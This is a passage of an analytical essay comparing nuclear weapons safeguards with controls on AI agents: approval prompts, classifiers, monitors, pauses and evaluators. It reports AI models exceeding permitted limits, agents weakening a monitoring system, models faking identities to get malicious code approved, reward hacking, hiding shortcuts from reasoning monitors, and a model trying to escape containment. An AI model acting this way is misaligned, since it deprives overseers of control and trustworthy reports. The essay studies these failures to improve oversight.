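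Arceneaux attributes the difference mainly to politics. Pakistan's army has repeatedly seized power and prefers weapons it can use quickly, while India's civilians have kept the army out of nuclear decisions. Feaver's other prediction was the reverse, that governments with obedient armies would delegate more.

But a comparison of two countries under similar threats can't show what either would do as a threat grew. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) uses a more helpful classification, based on whether leaders pass down the ability to use the weapons in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. As Narang also argues, every state must delegate at some point, because someone at the bottom of the chain of command has to be able to fire. A crisis gives leaders a reason to delegate earlier than they had planned.

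### Can an organisation stay safe for decades?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had very few serious accidents. They and others who share their view, known as high-reliability theorists, attribute the low number of accidents to backup staff and equipment, constant training, leaders who put safety first, junior staff who can act on problems they see, and a willingness to learn from errors.

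The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in complex ways and one failure quickly causes the next.

Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* and mostly sided with Perrow. Military leaders wanted readiness as well as safety, and people who might be blamed for an accident had reasons to hide what went wrong. Backups could also create new dangers. The bomber over Thule was a backup for the radar's communications. If it had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would in a Soviet attack.

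La Porte replied that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. He said high-reliability theorists had described what some unusually safe organisations did, and had stressed how demanding and expensive it was. They had never claimed, he added, that good organisation could prevent every accident.

The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation can't settle the dispute. By the 3/*n* rule, 80 years without one are compatible with a constant annual chance of up to about 4 percent. Near misses provide more evidence, but people can read them as proof either that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed.

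Minot and Malmstrom seem to support Sagan's view, since people stopped following strict procedures that had been in place for decades. High-reliability theorists could answer that safety declined because leaders had stopped prioritising it, as their theory predicts. Even if they are right, an organisation has to maintain demanding habits through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and the Air Force failed to do so.

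### Faster decisions with AI

The demand for speed has outlasted the Cold War. William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, recommended cancelling the option to launch under attack, but the National Security Archive (2019) reports that the government disregarded the advice. In 2017, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the criteria for launching on warning were "driven by physics" and that the president might have very little time, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

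Speeding up the launch crews would save little time. In an interview published by the National Park Service, Blair recalled that they could fire within 60 seconds of receiving an order. Most of the remaining delay comes from detecting an attack, assessing it and choosing a response, and AI might shorten all three.

Faster analysis could serve either requirement. Suppose a president has 12 minutes from the first warning, and officers need five minutes to assess the data. Software that did the same work in one minute would give the president 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. But planners could also use the four minutes saved to prepare more detailed attack options, or come to expect a quicker decision from the president. Whether AI makes a mistaken launch less likely depends partly on who gets the time it saves.

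Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon has so far concentrated its AI efforts on intelligence analysis, planning and office work, more than on nuclear operations. They add that it has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. They also mention progress on cybersecurity in the nuclear command system.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. Both governments have publicly committed to a principle that a fully automatic launch system would violate, and each can hold the other to it. But the statement is not a treaty, contains no means of verification, and does not cover Russia, which inherited the Soviet system for automating retaliation.

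The wording covers only the decision itself. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government had gone further and promised a human role in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Under the narrower wording, a president could have two minutes to approve the only option that an AI system recommended, and the decision would still count as human. Anthropic's testers also had the final say, and they approved most of the dangerous commands.

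The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the principle into operational safeguards. They could require officers to check any AI assessment against sensor data that the system has not processed, as officers did with the warning on NORAD's screens in November 1979.

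## Pressure to loosen controls on AI agents

The Strategic Air Command kept the Minuteman lock ineffective for years without the Secretary of Defense knowing. A developer who uses a coding agent can loosen its controls without secrecy, because most of them are settings the developer can change. The temptation is similar because the delay that controls cause is easier to notice than the harm they prevent.

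### Users who stop approving actions

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

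Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* casts some doubt on this reading, pointing out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

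Most turns probably need no correction, so that figure alone doesn't show neglect. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent), or because they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have been. Interrupting is also a weaker check than approving, because it comes after the agent has started. A user can stop a long search halfway but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions its models take for customers through its programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, 50 independent actions would still have a 33 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action.

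Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to steadily growing trust, and partly to users changing a default that required manual approval. But new and experienced users may be different kinds of people. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may have been willing to skip approvals from the start.

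People were also less involved in harder work. On the programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent in the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the pressure to stop checking is greatest on long tasks, where the agent also has the most chances to do harm.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, without asking first. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. The share of users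 with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.

Each of these rules may have been reasonable when the user wrote it. Someone who has approved the same test command thirty times learns little from the thirty-first prompt. But a rule that allows all Python programs also covers programs the agent hasn't written yet, and it can stay in force after the user moves on to more sensitive work.

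### Automatic approval by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which the classifier decides instead of the user, the default for new sessions. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and others who had chosen a default might see one prompt inviting them to switch. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

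Anthropic argued for the switch on grounds of productivity as well as safety. At business customers that had adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25 percent more pull requests (proposals to add finished code to a project). Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the comparison group, and the developers who took up auto mode may already have been more productive. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the code's quality.

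Even if the increase is real, somebody has to review the extra code. A team that spends the same total time reviewing 25 percent more pull requests has 20 percent less time for each. Removing the delay from one check can therefore make the next one more rushed.

A fair criticism of the switch from prompts to a classifier is that it removed a human check. Developers who read the prompts carefully have lost a working safeguard, at least until they turn the prompts back on. If such a developer used to catch 95 percent of dangerous commands, relying on a classifier that catches 89 percent raises the misses from 5 in 100 to 11. Some of these developers will never change the setting, since people tend to keep a program's defaults.

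Anthropic may also have fewer real cases for testing the next classifier if fewer people see prompts and refuse actions. Its March test of 52 real overreaching actions included some that employees had refused at the time.

Its defenders could reply that manual approval had already stopped working for most users. In Anthropic's tests, people caught about one dangerous command in seven. A quarter of sessions started in bypass mode, so if dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, manual approval could have caught at most 75 percent of them, even with perfect reviewers. At the rate seen in the tests, it would have caught about 10 percent.

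Auto mode also suspends the broadest permission rules, including those that allow any Python program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The new default is therefore stricter than the old one for users who had written such rules. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

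The defenders have the better argument about the typical user. But the switch did much less for people who had already given up on prompts, because a pinned default stayed in place. If a quarter of sessions still ran without any check and the classifier covered the rest, the overall catch rate would be about 67 percent instead of 89.

The standard Anthropic used is more questionable than the switch to auto mode. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That standard falls as users become more careless. If users approved everything, a classifier that caught one dangerous command in a hundred would pass. A fixed minimum catch rate would not depend on how careful users are.

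### OpenAI pauses and restarts

Developers also run agents inside their own companies, where the people who set the controls themselves want the work the agents do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which the company gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model went beyond its permitted limits in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so the company paused access.

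OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When it replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity and restored limited access.

OpenAI called the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative". The company says it has since tuned them to interrupt people less "without weakening the safeguards". A better monitor could achieve both, but raising the threshold would also reduce interruptions, and the monitor would then miss more. OpenAI published no catch rates or false-alarm rates from before and after the tuning, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

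The company itself would find one effect much easier to see than the other. Suppose the tuning cut the false-alarm rate from 2 to 1 percent. Over 10,000 harmless acts, the operator would see 100 fewer interruptions, and staff would be pleased within days. Suppose it also cut the catch rate from 90 to 85 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one that had not occurred, the operator would need to stage roughly this many harmful acts for each version:

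*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.85, the number is about 540. Testing both versions on the same acts would usually reduce it, but OpenAI describes its replay as covering only a "small set" of situations. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, which is reassuring only if its monitoring would have detected one.

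In August, OpenAI paused some model development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

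One reason was that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety policy. According to Fortune, the policy had committed the company to pausing at that level. OpenAI acted while the evidence was still preliminary, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September. The advance commitment seems to have helped, because the company did not have to decide from scratch, in the middle of a race, whether such a finding justified stopping.

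Anthropic had reached a different conclusion a few days earlier, saying in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

The companies were assessing different models, and a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop, so the contrast doesn't show which was more careful. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave each a reason to avoid delay. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to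 verify a model's alignment internally.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time for 11 days, after a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds that the company can now halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take only three or four more actions in that time, but people may need much longer to decide to give the order. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System*.

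### When a rival is less careful

A company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, allows for this directly. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

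1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition keeps two companies with this rule from taking turns lowering their safeguards. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival is still the less careful of the two, so the rule gives it no reason to lower its own. But one developer with very weak safeguards lowers the minimum for everyone.

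The first condition is harder to apply, because the framework doesn't define a meaningful increase. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a severe attack to 5 percent, and one company's looser safeguards would raise it to 5.2 percent. That company could call the difference negligible. If ten companies reasoned the same way, the chance would reach 7 percent.

The argument behind the clause is also stronger for misuse than for sabotage. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than they otherwise would. But a hostile agent working inside OpenAI would have access to OpenAI's own code, data and safety tests, and weak controls at another company would not reduce that danger.

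Anthropic's policy makes some promises depend on competitors, but it has no equivalent permission to lower safeguards to just above a rival's level. Until February 2026 the company had a simpler rule, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The reason it gives is that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

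An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
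| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt with similar or less effort | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the situation that creates the most pressure, which is having a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic does not firmly promise to delay in that case, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The first commitment can also end if a rival catches up, because it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

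Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, notes that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The old wording promised more than Anthropic was sure to deliver, but the embarrassment of breaking a promise still makes it harder to break.

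OpenAI has since proposed shared rules to reduce the pressure. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes its November plan, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The plan is partly meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind commercially, and OpenAI noted that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. Such a rule would help only if the companies agreed on which safeguards are adequate and someone could verify that they were in place.

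Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI is revising the policy that made it pause. OpenAI had written in the existing framework that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level, but it assessed Astra under the old version. OpenAI says the revision will combine its newer safeguards and go beyond the current framework. The new version may or may not keep the requirement for safeguards during development, which has already proved burdensome.

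### Who can resist a loosening

Outside evaluators gained more access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

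In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators could notice when a company relaxes a control, if that falls within their scope. They can't order the company to restore it, because they rely on agreements with the companies they assess and don't have a regulator's legal powers behind them, as bank examiners do. Publication delays matter too. A company can change a threshold in an afternoon, and if the report appears two months later, people will already be used to the change.

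Redactions are less harmful when somebody independent judges them. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its risk reports see nearly everything it removes from the public version, and the company asks them to state whether the redactions are justified and whether any are material to their disagreements with it. Readers then learn when something important is missing. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them.

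Employees usually learn about a change earlier than outsiders and may be able to object before it takes effect, but the company can fire them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out.

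The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public accounts don't show who is right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern, and a company can enforce its rules in a way that makes other employees afraid to speak up. Clear written terms on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would make both problems less likely.

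Anthropic's policy provides some protection of this kind. Staff can report violations anonymously and choose between recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and to give its board quarterly updates. But since July, it has promised to show its fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It cites the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. These reasons are sensible, but fewer people can now spot an error in the reports.

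Staff can also resign, and several of OpenAI's senior safety staff left in 2026. Freedman thought that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. The threat of departures may therefore have supported the pause, although people who leave can no longer object from inside. Outsiders can see little of such changes. For example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

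On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court can impose penalties and compel a company to produce documents, which no evaluator can do. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and this one may take years.

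The threat of a lawsuit also has two opposite effects. It raises the expected cost of a miss, which favours stricter controls. But it might also discourage companies from putting risks in writing, because a memo in which an engineer predicts the danger of loosening a control could become evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Courts would reduce that temptation if they treated the lack of a record of a decision to loosen a control as a sign of carelessness.

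### A procedure for loosening a control

Controls sometimes need loosening. People bypass a monitor that interrupts them too often, as Gusto found. The following procedure is an inference from these cases and the nuclear record, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before any trial of the looser setting, write down what evidence would justify it, including the lowest acceptable catch rate.
2. Give the decision to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the agents' output.
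3. Set an end date, after which the stricter setting returns unless the decision-maker renews the change on new evidence.
4. Decide in advance what will restore the stricter setting early, and make sure that it can be restored quickly.

The evidence for loosening a control should include a fixed standard, because a relative one can fall without anyone noticing. Anthropic's standard depended on how carelessly users approve prompts, and OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's safeguards. An operator could require that the looser setting still catch at least 85 percent of 540 staged harmful acts and cut false alarms by at least half. Agreeing on both figures beforehand prevents people who want the change from lowering the required catch rate once they have seen the reduction in false alarms.

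The choice of decision-maker matters. The Strategic Air Command, for example, was responsible for keeping missiles ready, so it had little reason to insist on a lock that might stop them. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the company's leaders, who take advice from an internal safety group but also answer for products and revenue. But someone judged only on preventing harm would have no reason to approve any loosening, so the decision-maker should see the false-alarm figures and hear from the people whose work the control delays. A large company might use a board committee or a senior safety officer with protected tenure, while in a small firm an outside adviser may be the only person independent enough to decide.

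An end date keeps a loosened control from staying in place because people forgot about it. The Minuteman codes stayed ineffective for about 15 years, and a coding agent's "don't ask again" rule may outlast the project that prompted it. If permission rules expired after 90 days, a user would have to confirm each one about four times a year, which is much less work than approving every command. The end date should come sooner if the operator gives the agent new tools or replaces the model, because the original tests no longer apply to the system in use.

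The trigger for early restoration, like the monitor it checks, can miss problems and raise false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 50 staged harmful acts through the monitor every week and restores the stricter setting after 10 or more misses. If the monitor's true miss rate is 10 percent, chance alone will set off the trigger in about 2.5 percent of weeks, or a little more than once a year. If the miss rate rises to 25 percent, the trigger has about an 84 percent chance of going off in the first week. A single serious harmful act in real use should also restore the stricter setting immediately.

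Restoring a control gets harder as people grow to rely on its absence. If a team produces 25 percent more code under automatic approval and then returns to manual prompts, it will face more prompts than before, and its reviewers will be out of practice. The operator should therefore occasionally switch back to the strict setting for a day and check that the work can continue.

A company under enough pressure can also repeal the procedure. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve any change and the company to publish the differences by the day the change takes effect. A waiting period of, say, 60 days after publication would give staff and evaluators time to object while the old rule still applied.

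## Where the comparison between the two fields fails

The procedure for loosening a control is based partly on the nuclear record. But AI agents differ from nuclear weapons in ways that change which controls are worth having, so an operator who copies nuclear practice without accounting for those differences may choose the wrong controls.

### Orders that almost never come

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) reports that, up to 2015, no warhead had detonated by accident and nobody had launched a weapon by mistake or without authority. Commanders therefore have almost no real cases to show how often their system would fail to carry out a valid order or would carry out an invalid one. They depend on exercises and component tests.

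AI agents supply real cases all day, but nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose the company with a million actions a day wants to know whether a new setting has raised its false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. It needs about 55,000 harmless actions under each setting by the sample-size formula used earlier for OpenAI's tuning, or somewhat more because actions within a session resemble each other. Its agents produce 55,000 in about 80 minutes. Detecting the fall in catch rate from that earlier example, however, requires 540 harmful acts under each setting. At ten harmful acts a day, that would take 54 days per setting, even if the company somehow learned of every act the monitor missed.

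Because AI controls are in frequent use, the pressure to loosen them is more constant than it was in the nuclear forces. A missile officer could serve a whole career without learning whether a coded lock would have delayed a real launch, whereas a developer can see within hours how often a monitor interrupted work. An operator can offset some of this pressure by staging harmful acts every week and reporting how many the monitor missed alongside its false alarms. Frequent use also allows cautious trials. An operator can try a new setting on 1 percent of sessions and withdraw it if it goes wrong. Nuclear forces cannot test a new launch procedure this way because they have no steady supply of real launches to try it on.

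The difference is smaller for everyday nuclear work. Warning officers met about a possible threat roughly twice a week, and airmen guard and move weapons every day. Chatham House, a London policy institute, warns that such repetitive duties can make staff less vigilant, and cites an American officer caught sleeping with a door open in 2013. Lessons from guarding and handling weapons probably apply to AI agents better than lessons from the launch order.

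### Acts that can be undone

Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but an operator can restore a deleted file from a backup or withdraw a faulty code change. In the CBS News piece *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, security technologist Bruce Schneier said that people need to be ready to undo unexpected actions by AI systems.

The possibility of undoing an act changes the cost of a miss in the earlier cost-based rule. Let *M* be the loss if the harm stands, *R* the cost of reversing it, and *d* the chance that somebody notices in time. The average loss from a miss is then

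*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *M*

If the loss is $100,000 and the repair costs $500, a 90 percent chance of noticing reduces the average loss to $10,450, so the monitor should require nearly ten times as much evidence before it flags an act. With only a 20 percent chance, the average loss is still $80,100 and the threshold should hardly change.

Backups protect better against overreach than against sabotage, because overreach tends to leave visible damage. A hidden weakness in a program is easy to remove once someone finds it, but it may do harm before then. The operator also has to keep the backups where the agent can't alter them.

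Unlike a missile crew, an AI operator has several options between allowing an action and blocking it. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a transaction but not approve or execute it. An operator could also delay an agent's emails by an hour, or have the agent work on a copy of a database until someone accepts the changes.

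Backups still cannot reverse some acts. CBS News reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The attempts failed, but if someone had approved the code, deleting it later would not have reversed anything it had already done.

A developer can also return a model to an earlier state, which no commander can do with an embittered officer. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in its tasks instead of doing them properly. It discarded three days of training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). But returning to an earlier state removes only what the model learned after that state was saved.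 In April, Anthropic reviewed its training environments and found reward hacking, broken tasks, wrong settings or similar faults in more than 10 percent of those in use. A restored model trained in the same environments could pick up the same habits.

### Controls that change the agent

Warheads corrode and age, but they don't change in response to their locks. An AI agent may respond to a check within a single session, as Codex did when it switched download tools after Sophos's software blocked the first one. Training can cause a more lasting change because it pushes a model towards any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that merely avoids a penalty.

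Google published an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, also called reward hacking, to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Monitors often read this text for signs of trouble. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report.

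| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features typical of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts. If shortcuts rose in line with the second row, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

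In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The result also does not show that the model meant to conceal anything, because training reinforces behavior that avoids penalties, and leaving out mentions of shortcuts did so.

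An AI developer who catches a model in a harmful act takes a risk by training on it. An engineer can repair a flaw in a weapon without teaching the weapon anything. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops flagging it, the model may be behaving better or may only have become harder to catch, and the monitor's reports would look the same in both cases. Google's stated policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Developers could also keep one set of staged harmful acts out of training and use it only for measurement.

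That separation is hard to maintain. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 percent of Mythos's written reasoning to the reward calculation. The error also affected two earlier Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. It means that a developer can weaken a monitor without knowing, though it doesn't prove that any of these models learned to hide shortcuts.

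Training can also change how dangerous an agent is. ITmedia reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 real environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations afterwards, the model tried to break out of its restricted area, attack other systems and get around safety monitoring. It had not behaved as dangerously before this training. A test result for an agent may therefore no longer hold after the next round of training, while a result for a warhead usually holds until its parts age. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems, including through visible reasoning, are weakening.

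### The people trusted with weapons

An AI agent may be better compared with the officers and technicians who handle a warhead than with the warhead itself. Like an agent, they adapt to checks, have legitimate access and may have motives that nobody else knows. Nuclear forces have had to control such people for decades, so their experience with staff may be more useful for AI control than their experience with hardware.

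The main American system for this is the Personnel Reliability Program, set out in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) classes it as an administrative procedure, like the two-person rule, that works alongside guards and engineered safety features. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes how candidates went through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a file review and an interview. After certification, commanders constantly assess their staff, and the standards apply off duty too, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014).

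Abrams collected the number of people removed each year.

| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

From 1975 to 1990, commanders removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals and alcohol abuse for about 10 percent. The other reasons were negligence, serious offences, poor attitude, and mental or physical traits that made someone unreliable.

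These figures show how often the programme removed people, but give little indication of how many unreliable people it missed. The share removed could fall because commanders became lax or because fewer people had problems. Abrams found no evidence of laxity and thought drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy, introduced in 1981, mattered most. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that when Abrams raised concerns about the numbers that year, a Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with its programme.

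The number of unstable people working with nuclear weapons at any one time depends on how long each problem goes unnoticed, so Abrams was wrong to infer from the 1990 removals that there were at least 1,900. If commanders took six months on average to discover a problem, 1,900 removals a year would imply about 950 such people at once. If they took two years, it would imply 3,800. These figures leave out people the programme never caught, and they include some who were removed for being careless rather than unstable.

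Events at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State are better evidence that the programme missed people it should have caught. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men connected with the base, all certified under the programme at some point, killed themselves or other people. Two were technicians who would have helped carry out an order to fire their submarine's missiles. Recent reviews had found nothing to disqualify any of the four. One technician was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and describe himself as a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. None of the killings involved a nuclear weapon, and other safeguards existed to prevent these men from launching a missile. But the cases show that continuous observation can fail when the people who notice warning signs aren't the ones who decide whether someone stays certified.

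The programme also faces the always/never dilemma. Its rules came to describe it as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war, so unscreened people could take charge of weapons when a mistake would be most dangerous. Even in peacetime, the programme can distract staff from the work it is meant to protect. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that reviews in 2014 found that the military's reliability programmes were too complex and that frequent inspections had led units to focus more on passing them than on whether staff were reliable.

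### Models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed treating AI models as insider risks, the term security staff use for employees who could do harm with their legitimate access. His reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, and the controls should allow for that. He said models should be treated this way "not because they are necessarily malicious", according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks'*.

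The proposal shares AI control's starting point, since it doesn't require proof that a model is hostile. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles, several of which resemble rules for staff. A model should not grant itself permissions or be the only check on its own work, and its actions should leave records that it can't alter. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, which he likens to an emergency brake, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. The advice is sound, though Microsoft may benefit if customers buy more controls, because it supplies AI models and infrastructure to other companies.

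The comparison with staff fails when an operator runs many copies of one model. Each of 1,000 employees might have an independent 4 percent chance of being untrustworthy. But if an operator runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 4 percent chance of being untrustworthy, then in the simplest case either all the copies are untrustworthy or none are.

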